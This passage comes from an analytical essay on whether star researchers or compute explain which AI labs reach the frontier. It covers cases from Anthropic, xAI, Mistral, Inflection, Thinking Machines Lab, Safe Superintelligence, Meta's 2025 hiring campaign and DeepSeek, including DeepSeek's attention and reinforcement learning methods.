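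Most of Anthropic's funding arrived after its models had succeeded. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Files Confidentially for IPO in Race With OpenAI* (2026) describes a $65 billion funding round in May 2026, when Anthropic had already moved ahead of OpenAI in several areas. Mowshowitz points out that the company had raised $141 billion and still held $131 billion of it. Its wealth in late 2026 is therefore mostly a result of reaching the frontier, and the more than $7 billion it had raised or been promised before Claude 3 Opus better indicates how much it needed to get there.

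Anthropic's founders also stayed. According to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in November, a company owned by the seven co-founders has 50.1 per cent of the votes on most matters. Anthropic is the best case for the lead reading because a group from one leading laboratory stayed together for almost six years and overtook that laboratory. But people also want to stay at a successful company, so Anthropic's progress may partly explain the founders' loyalty.

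### xAI's chips and its founders

xAI reached first place faster than Anthropic and relied more openly on compute. Musk's 11 co-founders included Jimmy Ba, who co-invented Adam, the optimiser from which AdamW descends, and Igor Babuschkin, who had worked at both DeepMind and OpenAI. In 2024, xAI built a cluster in Memphis called Colossus, installing its first 100,000 H100 chips in 122 days by its own account. Musk had said that Grok-2 needed about 20,000. Grok 3, trained on Colossus, took first place on Chatbot Arena when it came out in February 2025, and Artificial Analysis ranked its successor, Grok 4, first on its own index that July.

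Nearly all of xAI's founders were still at the company when Grok 3 appeared, so the model's success can't show that chips alone were enough. xAI also started when much of the basic method for building such models was public.

At least six of the 11 had left xAI by February 2026, when SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, bought it. The combined business released Grok 4.5 that July, one of the new models that *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) discusses. On Design Arena, where people compare web applications built by anonymous models, Grok 4.5 scored 1271 and the leader, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, scored 1333. If these scores work like chess ratings, Grok 4.5 would win about 41 per cent of votes against Claude Sonnet 5. By November, the company had no model in the top three on Artificial Analysis' index.

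A chip shortage is unlikely to explain xAI's decline, because SpaceX was renting Anthropic the chips that had taken xAI to the frontier. Anthropic's models earned enough to pay for them. Your AI Reference (2026), citing CNBC's account of SpaceX's prospectus, reports that Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month for capacity at Colossus 1 until May 2029, though either side can end the deal with 90 days' notice. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* adds that Anthropic also gained access to Colossus 2.

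xAI slipped when it had plenty of compute and had lost much of its founding team, which is some of the better evidence that people affect who leads. But the sale to SpaceX, changes in management and the rapid progress of three larger rivals all came in the same period. SpaceX may also have rented out Colossus 1 because it preferred to train on newer chips elsewhere. And some founders may have left because they already saw xAI falling behind.

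### Two companies that came close with less money

Mistral's founders knew how to train a model efficiently. Arthur Mensch had co-written the Chinchilla paper on dividing compute between model size and data, and Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix had worked on Meta's first Llama model. Mistral released Mistral Large ten months after they founded the company in Paris. Mensch told the Wall Street Journal that the model had cost less than €20 million (about $22 million) to train. In Mistral's own tests, it answered 81 per cent of questions correctly on MMLU, a broad academic benchmark, compared with 86 per cent for GPT-4.

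A few dozen people at Mistral had come close to matching the original GPT-4, then 11 months old, for very little money. But GPT-4 Turbo was already better, and Mistral Large would have won only about 37 per cent of votes against it. Mistral then concentrated on open-weight models and business customers, many of them European. Its three founders have stayed, so keeping the founding team together isn't enough to reach the frontier.

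Inflection had three times as much money as Mistral and a more famous founder. Mustafa Suleyman had co-founded DeepMind, and Karén Simonyan had been one of its leading researchers. The third founder, Reid Hoffman, had co-founded LinkedIn and knew how to raise capital. On 7 March 2024, Inflection announced that its latest model, Inflection-2.5, averaged more than 94 per cent of GPT-4's scores after training with 40 per cent as much compute.

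Twelve days later, Microsoft hired Suleyman, Simonyan and most of Inflection's 70 or so employees. Microsoft reportedly paid about $650 million, mainly to license Inflection's models, in one of the first licence-and-hire deals. Inflection's chatbot, Pi, had about a million daily users but little revenue, and the company turned to selling AI to businesses. Its technical work had gone well, if its own tests were accurate, but it had no way to pay for ever larger models. Anthropic had also released Claude 3 Opus three days before Inflection's announcement, so a model on par with GPT-4 was no longer among the best.

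The Inflection team's first large model at Microsoft, MAI-1-preview, ranked only 13th on LMArena when it appeared in August 2025, though the team still hadn't had a fair trial with frontier-scale compute. Microsoft could afford far more compute, but its contract with OpenAI had limited the size of the models it could train by itself. MAI-1-preview used about 15,000 H100 chips, far fewer than xAI had in Colossus.

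### Thinking Machines Lab and its first model

Mira Murati started Thinking Machines Lab with several former OpenAI colleagues, including John Schulman and Barret Zoph. Investors put in $2 billion at a $12 billion valuation before the company had a product. On 15 July 2026, it released Inkling, an open-weight model that uses 41 billion of its 975 billion parameters at a time. Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling* (2026) says the model "is not the strongest overall model available today, open or closed".

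Inkling did well on Design Arena, scoring 1257, three points below OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 76 below Claude Sonnet 5. The gap with Sonnet corresponds to Inkling winning about 39 per cent of votes against Sonnet. Building web applications is a narrow skill, so even a strong result would not have met the test of a general model.

The published details allow a rough estimate of how much compute went into Inkling. Training takes about six operations for each active parameter and each token:

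6 × 41 billion parameters × 45 trillion tokens ≈ 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP

Inkling's estimated pretraining compute is less than a third of what Meta used for its largest Llama 3 model two years earlier. Outside estimates for Grok 3 are around 5 × 10²⁶ operations, more than 40 times Inkling's figure. The Inkling estimate leaves out reinforcement learning, which may have added a good deal, but the pretraining was small for a model released in 2026. Even a very good team would have had trouble making up for that large a gap in compute.

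The company had also lost much of its team. Zoph and two colleagues had returned to OpenAI, and The Next Web's *Meta has hired five founding members of Mira Murati’s Thinking Machines Lab* (2026) reported in April that another founding member had gone to xAI. Lilian Weng left two weeks after Inkling's release and wrote that the workload had damaged her health, as Constantin reported. Murati and Schulman stayed, and Soumith Chintala, who created the widely used AI software PyTorch, became chief technology officer.

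Thinking Machines Lab finished a very large model, Inkling, despite these losses, so the people who left weren't indispensable for that. Nobody can tell from Inkling whether they would have made it better, because the company was also short of compute. The company also aimed from the start to let customers fine-tune models, which they can do with its main product, Tinker. It offers Inkling mainly as a good base for this.

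### What Safe Superintelligence has released

Ilya Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence in June 2024 with Daniel Levy and Daniel Gross. GZERO Media's *What is “safe” superintelligence?* reported at the time that Sutskever did not intend to build any products before achieving superintelligence, or AI far more capable than people. Gross left for Meta a year later. By July 2026, the company had raised more than $7 billion but released no notable models or research papers, according to SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026).

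On 26 August, Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) reported that Gavin Baker, an SSI investor, expected the company's first language model by early the following week. No confirmed release followed, so outsiders have no model to evaluate and can't count the company as a success or a failure.

Nvidia saw some of the secret research before it invested in July, and announced that Safe Superintelligence had reached significant milestones. But Nvidia is a poor judge, since Globes expects Safe Superintelligence to spend the investment of about $5 billion on Nvidia's chips. Sutskever told Bloomberg that the research was "worthy of scaling up". Dina (2026) reports in *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* that the company plans to have ten times as much compute within 12 months. If Sutskever is right, his team had ideas that it couldn't test properly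 with the chips it had, even after two years and billions of dollars.

Globes cites unnamed experts who believe, so far without confirmation, that the company has found a way for a model to update its own parameters as it reads, so that it keeps what it learns. If a release showed that roughly 50 people had made this work before the large laboratories did, it would be unusually direct evidence that a small group of researchers can determine the pace of frontier progress, because the advance would be new to the whole field.

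### What separated the successes from the rest

All six companies had famous founders, so that doesn't explain why some passed and others failed. The amount of money they raised fits the results better. Anthropic and xAI had each raised at least $7 billion, counting pledges, when they passed. Mistral, Inflection and Thinking Machines Lab had raised between $0.5 billion and about $2 billion before the models in the table. The price of competing has also risen steeply. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic was spending about $2 billion a month on compute.

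Investors funded these companies largely because of who founded them. *Safe Superintelligence Inc*, an encyclopedia article, attributes much of the interest in that company to Sutskever's reputation, when the company had about 20 employees, no revenue and a valuation of $30 billion. A star researcher may therefore help a company most by attracting good engineers and investors who will pay for chips. The star would then be valuable even if dozens of less famous people could have made the same technical decisions. Separating the effect of reputation from that of skill would require start-ups with billions of dollars and unknown researchers, which investors rarely fund. The closest example is DeepSeek, which grew out of a Chinese hedge fund.

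The success rate also depends on which companies are counted. Two of these six passed, but the six were included because they are well known, and a start-up that ran out of money early would probably not be. Adding Character.AI and Adept, which also set out to build large general models, lowers the rate to two of eight. Leaving out Mistral, Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines Lab because they had other aims raises it to two of three. Excluding those three is generous, since a company that can't keep up has a strong incentive to adopt a different aim.

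Even without these choices, six cases are too few to show much. If they were a random sample of star-founded companies, a 95 per cent confidence interval for the true success rate would run from about 4 to 78 per cent. The pattern in funding is weak evidence too. Of the five companies that have released a model, the two that passed are also the two best funded, but there would be a one-in-ten chance of that even if funding made no difference. Anyone who tried four unrelated explanations, such as money, timing, management and the founders' loyalty, would have about a one-in-three chance of finding at least one that fitted perfectly.

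## Meta's 2025 hiring campaign and its results

In 2025 Meta already had money and chips and set out to hire elite researchers, whereas most star founders start with researchers and need money for chips. No other company has come as close to buying elite talent directly, so the campaign is a good test of how much such people can change a company's position.

### Llama 4 and Behemoth

Meta released two open-weight models, Llama 4 Scout and Llama 4 Maverick, on 5 April 2025. Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* ranks Maverick 15th of the 101 models it tracked at the time. Meta had advertised second place for Maverick on Chatbot Arena, but the version it submitted was specially tuned for conversation. The downloadable version later ranked 32nd.

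Critics also alleged that Meta had trained its models on test questions. An executive replied that this was "simply not true", according to Fortune (2026). Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist at the time, said after leaving the company that the team had "fudged" some of the results, according to The Next Web. His remark could refer to the special version, and it doesn't establish that anyone trained on test questions.

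Meta was still training a much larger model, Behemoth. In May, the Wall Street Journal reported that engineers were struggling to improve it enough and that Meta had postponed its release. Meta never released it.

### What Meta bought

In June 2025, Meta paid $14.3 billion for a 49 per cent non-voting stake in Scale AI, a supplier of training data, and made Scale's 28-year-old chief executive, Alexandr Wang, its first chief AI officer. Ars Technica's *Inside Meta's attempts to play catch-up with AI* (2026) describes the appointment as a bet on an outsider's urgency over a veteran researcher's experience. The largest payment of the campaign therefore bought a stake in a data company and brought in a manager who had not led a frontier training run.

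Most of the researchers came from OpenAI. SemiAnalysis counts at least 14 hires by the end of June, with a handful from Anthropic and Google. The OpenAI hires included Trapit Bansal, as well as Shengjia Zhao and Hongyu Ren, who had helped build o1. Joel Pobar came from Anthropic and Jack Rae from Google DeepMind. Jason Wei, Hyung Won Chung and Zhiqing Sun followed from OpenAI. Many of the hires already knew one another, which should have helped them, as it helped analysts who moved in groups.

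The sums in the press range from well documented to doubtful:

| Payment or offer | Reported size | How well established |
|---|---|---|
| Stake in Scale AI | $14.3 billion | Confirmed. Both companies announced the deal, and the valuation Scale gave, over $29 billion, fits the price |
| Signing bonuses for OpenAI staff | Up to $100 million each | Disputed. Sam Altman made the claim; Meta's technology chief told staff that only a few leadership posts carried such sums, and not as signing bonuses |
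| Package for Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder of Thinking Machines Lab | Up to $1.5 billion over six years | Disputed. A Meta spokesman called the account inaccurate |
| Buying out the venture fund of Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross | Over $1 billion | Reported, without a published price |
| Offer to buy Thinking Machines Lab | About $1 billion | Alleged in press reports |

Altman had a reason to make Meta's offers sound extravagant, and Meta had a reason to play them down before its other employees heard about them. Even the highest figures are small compared with Meta's infrastructure spending, which The Next Web puts at $115 billion to $135 billion for 2026. The Scale deal cost about a ninth of that. The offers don't show that these researchers were many times better than the people Meta already had, because small differences in ability can lead to large differences in pay (the superstar effect).

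### A year of reorganisation

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, put the new hires into a division called Meta Superintelligence Labs. In August 2025, Meta split the division into four groups. Wang led TBD Lab, which builds the large language models, and Friedman led products and applied research. FAIR, Meta's older research laboratory, kept fundamental research, and Aparna Ramani ran infrastructure. Meta dissolved the team that had built Llama.

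The same month, at least two recruits returned to OpenAI after less than a month at Meta, and the Wall Street Journal reported that Meta had frozen hiring in the division. Meta called the pause ordinary organisational planning. In October it cut about 600 jobs, mainly at FAIR and in infrastructure, but none at TBD Lab. LeCun left in November after Meta asked him to report to Wang. He raised $1 billion for a new company, AMI Labs, and drew nearly all of its founding team from Meta's research staff. Because Meta was losing experienced researchers while it hired new ones, a list of its hires overstates what it gained.

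Meta resumed hiring, and by April 2026 it employed five of the founding members of Thinking Machines Lab, including Tulloch, who had joined in October. In April it also recruited three people from OpenAI's computing team, one of whom had left by July because of the culture in Meta's infrastructure organisation, according to SemiAnalysis. The three had worked on getting chips rather than designing models, so Meta evidently thought this experience was scarce too.

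### The Muse models

Meta Superintelligence Labs released its first model, Muse Spark, nine months after Zuckerberg announced the division. Unlike Llama, it was not open-weight. Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark* (2026) gave the model 52 points on the firm's overall index, where Maverick had scored 18. The later scores below come from the firm's reports on *Muse Spark 1.1*, *Muse Spark 1.2*, *Muse Spark 1.3* and *Muse Ember*, except Muse Wonder Full's, which comes from Chen's *Meta Muse Wonder Full Ties Claude Sonnet 5.5 on AI* (2026).

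| Release in 2026 | Model | Score | Standing at release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 April | Muse Spark | 52 | Fourth, behind models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic |
| 9 July | Muse Spark 1.1 | 51 | 9 points behind Claude Fable 5 |
| 5 August | Muse Spark 1.2 | 54 | 7 points behind Claude Opus 5 |
| 2 September | Muse Spark 1.3 | 61 (62 for a preview version) | 5 points behind Claude Fable 5.1 (4 for the preview) |
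| 12 October | Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full | 56 for Full | 2 points behind Claude Opus 5.5 |
| 9 November | Muse Ember | 36 | Level with Claude Haiku 5.5, at a third of the cost |

Artificial Analysis also evaluated another Meta model, Muse Glimmer, on 10 August. Ember is Meta's smallest model and was never meant to lead.

Artificial Analysis kept changing its tests, so the scores don't rise steadily. Muse Spark's score, originally 52, had fallen to 43 by July. On the version in use in September, the three updates scored 53, 57 and 61, while the best models available at the time of each release scored 62, 63 and 66. Meta's distance from the leader shrank from 9 points to 6 and then 5 in two months.

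The two-point gap in October was less reliable. On 27 October, Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced a harder index, with 60 per cent of its weight on tests whose questions or answers are private. Claude Opus 5.5 again scored 58. Models from Anthropic and OpenAI took the first five places, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon came next with 50, so Muse Wonder Full, which the firm also tested, must have scored 50 or less. In two weeks the gap had grown from 2 points to at least 8, though neither model had changed. Meta may have tuned its model to well-known tests, or the new index may give more weight to work at which the model is weaker. Argon's score also fell, by three points.

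Muse Wonder, the version that Meta sells to developers, scored 44 in November, 17 points behind Google's third-placed Gemini 4 Neon.

### The gap before and after

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines dozens of benchmarks into one score, so models from 2025 and 2026 can be compared on the same scale. The first Claude 3.5 Sonnet is set at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. In Epoch AI's data, Meta's Maverick scored 133.1, which was 12.0 points below the best model at the time, Gemini 2.5 Pro. A year later, Meta's Muse Spark scored 155.1, which was 2.6 points below GPT-5.4 Pro.

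Epoch AI found that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, Meta went from ten months behind the leader to just over two. The improvement is somewhat smaller when measured by release dates. OpenAI's first reasoning models passed Maverick's score seven months before Maverick was released, and Claude Opus 4.6 passed Muse Spark's score two months before Muse Spark was released. Epoch AI's error range for Muse Spark is 151.5 to 163.7, so the model could have been level with the leader or about five months behind.

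SemiAnalysis was less impressed, writing that Muse Spark trailed two Chinese open-weight models, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6, on most benchmarks. Epoch AI, however, rates Kimi K2.6 more than three points lower than Muse Spark. SemiAnalysis tried Muse Spark 1.1 in July and judged it about as good for general work with tools as Claude Opus 4.6, which was then five months old. Its engineers noticed that Meta's model tended to ignore warnings in code instead of fixing them, and they did not switch to it.

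### People, chips, management and time

Some of Meta's improvement would probably have happened anyway. Its best score rose 22.0 points over the year, while the best score overall rose 12.7. Meta would have needed more than half of its improvement just to keep the gap from growing.

Alibaba, which did not hire OpenAI's researchers on a comparable scale, offers a rough guide to how Meta might have done without the campaign. Its Qwen2.5-Max scored 133.5 in January 2025, almost the same as Maverick, and a preview of Qwen 3.6 Max scored 150.2 in April 2026. Meta started two months later and finished five points higher. If the comparison holds, new people, chips and management together put Meta somewhere between four and seven months ahead of where it would have been. But the error ranges of the two final scores overlap, and Meta could buy far more chips than Alibaba, so the researchers' own contribution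 could be much smaller.

The case for crediting the researchers is strongest for reasoning. Llama 4 had no reasoning model in April 2025. GPT-4.5, which also wasn't a reasoning model, led Maverick by only 4.6 points, so most of the 12-point gap was between models that reasoned and models that did not. Meta then hired people who had built o1, and its next model reasoned well. But Alibaba and Moonshot AI built reasoning models without hiring o1's developers. The hires may have saved Meta some months of trial and error, but it's hard to argue that Meta could not have learned the same things without them.

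Llama 4 is the best evidence in this case that people or management, not hardware, were holding Meta back. By Epoch AI's estimates, Maverick took about a seventeenth of the compute that Meta had used for its largest Llama 3 model nine months earlier, and still scored higher. Meta had the compute for a bigger model, Behemoth, but could not make it good enough to release.

Compute probably mattered more for the later models. Meta reports in *Muse Wonder* (2026) that it trained the two Wonder models from larger base models at Prometheus, its new gigawatt-scale data centre. In Meta's own tests, Muse Wonder Full did better on unfamiliar tasks than the trend for Muse Spark 1.3 predicted, which Meta attributes to the stronger base models. SemiAnalysis projected that Meta would have more AI compute than either OpenAI or Anthropic by the end of 2026, although advertising and recommendations would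 use a good part of it.

Thousands of less famous employees also contributed. In late May 2026, Meta assigned about 3,000 engineers, including 70 per cent of its new graduates, to write reinforcement learning tasks full-time. It had also begun recording employees' screens, which helps it base these tasks on real office work. SemiAnalysis considers this one of Meta's most underrated advantages. The timing is consistent with that view, since most of the gains in Muse Spark 1.2 and 1.3 were in multi-step work and tool use, which such tasks train. On one test of banking work, the score rose from 35 to 47 per cent between the two versions. Meta has not published how much of the gain came from the new tasks, but its decision to reassign 3,000 engineers suggests that it needed more than a few dozen exceptional people.

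The effect of management is the hardest to isolate. Wang arrived with the researchers, and within a few months Meta replaced the Llama team, closed its models and concentrated language-model work in one group. An effective manager might have achieved much of this with the old staff. The researchers might also have done better under a more experienced manager. Current and former employees told Ars Technica about early research problems and internal politics.

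### Did the campaign work?

One view is that the campaign worked, but slowly. Zuckerberg had to rebuild the organisation before it could produce anything. Meta then released four versions of Muse Spark in five months, and from July onwards each was closer to the leader than the last. Google's experience suggests that a new generation of models takes at least a year, so nobody should have expected results in 2025. SemiAnalysis took this view in July 2026, when it advised judging Meta by its rate of improvement and did not expect the company to match OpenAI or Anthropic before the end of the year.

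Other companies' progress over the same period weakens this account. Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026) reported that six laboratories had a model above 50 points in mid-July, up from two in early June. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 scored 51, Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored 57, and Grok 4.5 scored 54 after at least half of xAI's co-founders had left. If several companies gained on the leaders at the same time, much of Meta's recovery may have come from methods spreading through the field.

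The other view is that Meta's spending returned it to the leading group but did not put it ahead. That fits every overall ranking so far. Meta has come first on single tests, such as one of reading long documents, but never on the overall index, despite hiring some of o1's main contributors and spending more on infrastructure than almost anyone. This view does not explain as well why the gap kept narrowing until October, since a company that had bought only a place in the group should have levelled off sooner. It may also be too early to conclude that Meta cannot take the lead, because the first Muse model is only eight months old.

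The second view fits the evidence better for now, mainly because Meta's best result did not hold up when the tests changed and its rivals moved further ahead in November. On the lead reading, Meta should have gained more ground than its compute would explain. It probably did between Llama 4 and Muse Spark, when compute had not been its main problem, but the case for any such gain since then is weak. The replacement reading fits less well, because Alibaba and Moonshot made much of the same progress without hiring the same people. The best score on Epoch AI's index kept rising in a straight line while Meta hired researchers from other companies. Both the pace reading and the view that these researchers never set the field's pace predict this steady rise.

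## DeepSeek's research team

Meta tried to reach the frontier by hiring people who had already worked there, while the Chinese company DeepSeek relied mainly on people without that experience. Liang Wenfeng founded DeepSeek in 2023 and funded it through his hedge fund, High-Flyer. In December 2024, its V3 model scored 94.1 on SemiAnalysis' combined index, almost level with the 95.5 scored by OpenAI's GPT-4o, which was then seven months old.

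### Who wrote DeepSeek's papers

DeepSeek credits its staff by name, so outsiders can study the team. *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (Zegart and Johnston, 2025) covers the 223 people credited on DeepSeek's first five major papers. It uses OpenAlex, a free catalogue of research publications, to reconstruct their careers from the institutions listed on their publications and to measure their standing by citations. In June 2026, Zegart and Johnston added the papers on V3.2 and V4 in an update for the Hoover Institution.

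| | April 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 5 | 7 |
| Authors | 223 | 356 |
| Authors with known affiliations | 201 | 271 |
| Of these, only ever at Chinese institutions | 111 (55.2%) | 145 (53.5%) |
| Authors with any US affiliation | 49 | 80 |
| Authors on every paper | 31 | 31 |
| Median citations, all authors | 249 | 681 |
| Median citations, authors on every paper | 501 | About 1,200 |

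Of the authors who had moved between countries, 70.3 per cent ended up in China. The 2025 study's list of American institutions where authors had studied or worked includes Google but not OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI. The list could omit jobs that produced no publications, but it suggests few of DeepSeek's researchers learned their trade at an American frontier company.

### What authorship and citations miss

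OpenAlex often confuses people who share a name, and many different Chinese names are spelled the same in the Latin alphabet. *Accuracy Assessment of OpenAlex and Clarivate Scholar ID with an LLM-Assisted Benchmark* (Zhao and Chen, 2025) checked OpenAlex's records for 900 Chinese scholars and found that 87 had more than one identity, 72 had none, and some identities seemed to combine several people. OpenAlex's *When affiliation errors become a research security problem* advises analysts to confirm every match by hand.

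The 2025 study appears to confuse some DeepSeek authors with other people who have the same name. It shows Liang moving repeatedly between China and the United States, whereas a profile translated in ChinaTalk's *Deepseek* describes a purely local background, with a degree from Zhejiang University. The study also places DeepSeek authors at Boston Children's Hospital and several drug companies. Such errors create false foreign careers and inflate citation counts, so the true share of authors who never left China may be higher than 53.5 per cent, and their citation counts may be lower.

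The same problem affects the figure of 70.3 per cent. Someone who works at DeepSeek is normally in China, so a latest affiliation elsewhere probably belongs to a former employee, an outside collaborator or a namesake. The studies also have no affiliation for 85 of the 356 authors. Even if every match is correct, the share who never left Chinese institutions could be from 41 to 65 per cent, depending on where those 85 people have been.

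Not all of the authors are researchers. DeepSeek's credits for V3 list 197 authors, including 30 people in data annotation and 17 in business and compliance. Citations are also a poor measure of experience, since everyone on a famous paper gets the same credit. Zegart and Johnston attribute part of the rise in citations from 2025 to 2026 to the attention DeepSeek's own papers received. Their update gives the core group's earlier median citation count as roughly 700, although the first study printed 501.

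### How much the core of 31 shows

Thirty-one people appear on every paper, which seems to support the idea that a small team matters most, but that number depends heavily on one paper. DeepSeek-Coder-V2, which describes a programming model, lists only 39 authors, so the group could not be larger than 39. The group leaves out anyone who was essential to pretraining but did not work on that model, and it includes one person who split their time between engineering and data annotation. The credits for R1, DeepSeek's first major reasoning model, are more selective and name 18 core contributors.

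The core is also less stable than it looks. Nobody can join a group defined by having been on every earlier paper, so if it still has 31 members after two more papers, they should be the same 31 people. Yet 冯 (2026), in *DeepSeek无人创业*, names four of them who had joined other companies by April 2026. Luo Fuli went to Xiaomi, Wang Bingxuan to Tencent, Ruan Chong to the self-driving company DeepRoute, and Guo Daya, one of R1's core contributors, to ByteDance. DeepSeek's papers can credit people who have already left, so someone who appears on all seven may no longer work there.

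Even so, 冯 reports that few core researchers have left and almost none have founded companies. Liang told investors in early 2026 that the greatest risk on the way to human-level AI was failing to keep the team stable. He built the team largely from graduates, but he evidently thinks it would be hard to rebuild. DeepSeek has since given staff share options, and its valuation has passed 500 billion yuan (about $70 billion) with only a few hundred employees.

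### Whether the team was young and inexperienced

In July 2024, Liang told 36Kr that his staff were "mostly fresh graduates from top universities", along with doctoral students close to finishing and people a few years out of university. He said that everyone behind V2, the model DeepSeek had released that May, was local and that none had returned from abroad. He also said that the world's top 50 specialists might not be in China, but that perhaps DeepSeek could train such people itself.

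Zegart and Johnston conclude that the team was "not so green after all", noting that the 31 had a median of 501 citations, compared with 338 for the 265 authors credited on OpenAI's o1. However, this compares a selected group with a whole team. The median for all of DeepSeek's authors was 249, and OpenAI's average was about four times DeepSeek's because its team included a few extremely well-known people. The 31 also had a median of 51 publications, which is a lot for recent graduates and may be another sign that the data combined the records of people with the same name.

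Distinguishing research experience from experience at a frontier company makes the two descriptions easier to reconcile. A doctoral student can have several well-cited papers without having worked on a large training run. On this evidence, DeepSeek's researchers were probably young and already capable, but mostly without the frontier experience that American companies were paying so much for.

Liang never dismissed experience altogether. In 2023 he said that a company with short-term goals was right to hire people with "ready experience" (Fortune, 2025). DeepSeek now has more short-term goals. In May 2026 it hired a former Jane Street trading firm engineer for its agent software team (Chow, 2026, *DeepSeek adds former Jane Street engineer to harness team*). A month later it planned to at least double the size of every department (Hale, 2026, *'Humanity now stands on the eve of AGI'*). In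 September it advertised about 150 posts for engineers with two to ten years of experience and none for researchers (Tao, 2026, *DeepSeek to hire 150 engineers as AI race shifts to systems, applications*). So the preference for beginners seems to apply mainly to research.

### Multi-head latent attention

The team's methods are better evidence of its ability than its citations. One method reduces the memory a model needs to generate text. A transformer produces one token at a time and compares it with all the earlier ones. It keeps the earlier tokens' keys and values in a cache so that it doesn't have to recalculate them at every step. Each layer has many attention heads, which capture different relationships between tokens, and each head normally has its own keys and values. In long texts, the cache becomes so large that a chip can serve only a few users at once.

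DeepSeek introduced multi-head latent attention (MLA) in V2. Instead of all the keys and values, the model stores one short summary of each token and derives the rest from it:

- summary: c = W₁ × h
- keys: k = W₂ × c
- values: v = W₃ × c

Here h is the layer's internal description of the token, and the model learns the three grids of numbers, W₁ to W₃, during training. Each layer of V2 has 128 heads, each with a key and a value of 128 numbers, so ordinary attention would store 2 × 128 × 128 = 32,768 numbers per token. MLA stores 576, of which 512 are the summary and 64 help record the token's position.

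The model doesn't have to rebuild the keys, because it uses them only in products with queries. It can get the same product by applying W₂ to the query and multiplying the result by the summary. The usual way of encoding position would have prevented this, because it rotates each key by an amount that depends on the token's position. DeepSeek therefore put the position into a separate small key that all the heads share.

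Compared with DeepSeek's previous large model, V2 had a 93.3 per cent smaller cache and could generate text up to 5.76 times as fast. Part of the saving came from having fewer layers and storing each number less precisely. V2's low running costs let DeepSeek cut its prices so far that ByteDance, Alibaba and other Chinese companies cut theirs too.

MLA began with one young researcher, who studied how attention methods were evolving and decided to design an alternative. Liang said DeepSeek then formed a team, which took months to make the design work. Staff could use the company's chips without approval, and management gave promising ideas more resources. One person's research taste was therefore essential, but so were the engineers and a manager willing to back an unproven design. Another AI researcher, quoted in ChinaTalk's translation, said most companies would have stopped such an idea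 at the outset for lack of confidence.

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes two newer attention methods that also compress the cache across neighbouring tokens. With a million tokens of text, the larger V4 model needs a tenth of the cache that V3.2 does. V4 also uses the Muon optimiser, which Keller Jordan and Moonshot AI had developed in the open, so DeepSeek benefited from other teams' published work, just as those teams could benefit from DeepSeek's.

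### Group relative policy optimisation

DeepSeek's other well-known method made reinforcement learning cheaper. To learn from an answer, a model needs to know whether the answer was better than it would normally give. Developers usually trained a second model, often as large as the first, to predict how good an answer would be. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in early 2024 in a paper on mathematics, does without the second model. The first one answers the same question several times, and the training program compares the answers with one another:

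advantage of an answer = (its reward − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose a model answers a mathematics problem 16 times and gets it right four times, with a reward of 1 for each right answer and 0 for each wrong one. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training then makes the right answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely, but limits how much the model can change in one step. If all 16 answers are right or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the rewards, so someone still has to find problems of suitable difficulty.

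In 2019, researchers in Amsterdam had already proposed a similar comparison between answers. DeepSeek's larger contribution was to use the method at scale. It trained R1-Zero, an experimental version of R1, by reinforcement learning without first giving it worked examples to learn from, and the model developed long chains of reasoning. This came four months after OpenAI had shown with o1 that reasoning models worked. DeepSeek still used GRPO in V4. Zhihong Shao, the first author of the mathematics paper, is among the 31.

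### What V3 cost

DeepSeek reported that training V3 took 2.788 million chip-hours on Nvidia's H800, a version of the H100 made for China with slower connections between chips. At a rental price of $2 per chip-hour, the training cost about $5.6 million. The run occupied 2,048 chips for roughly two months and used about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than a tenth of the compute used to train Meta's largest Llama 3 model.

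This price covers only the training of the final model, not salaries, data collection, failed experiments or the earlier models on which DeepSeek had tested MLA. Denain and Wu found that final training runs took 9.6 to 22.6 per cent of research and development compute at other companies. If the same was true of V3, its research and development compute cost between $25 million and $58 million. Zegart and Johnston cite outside estimates of closer to half a billion dollars, which makes more sense as the cost of a whole stock of chips used for many projects.

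DeepSeek had a substantial supply of chips for a start-up. High-Flyer had publicly acknowledged owning 10,000 of Nvidia's older A100s, and 36Kr described it as the only Chinese company outside the technology giants with that many. Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis guessed that DeepSeek had more than 50,000 chips of the newer generation that includes the H800. If he was right, V3's final training run used about 4 per cent of them. DeepSeek's results therefore don't show what a talented new team could do without substantial compute.

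Still, DeepSeek was short of chips compared with American companies. Liang said that export bans on advanced chips were the problem and that money never had been. In 2024 he estimated that Chinese developers needed about four times as much computing power as the world's best developers to get the same result, with half of the gap coming from model design and training and half from data.

### DeepSeek's position in late 2026

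When DeepSeek released V4 in April 2026, it estimated that the model's reasoning was three to six months behind the frontier. Its next major model, V4.1 Flash, came out in September. 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek新模型V4.1 Flash发力，中美顶尖AI模型跑分差距缩至3%* (2026) reports Bloomberg Intelligence's finding that V4.1 Flash ranked sixth in the world on the LiveBench benchmark, scoring 81.1 compared with 83.4 for Anthropic's best model. Franzen (2026), in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts with $0.003/1M off-peak cached-input rate*, found stronger evidence that the model was good value for money than that it led in ability.

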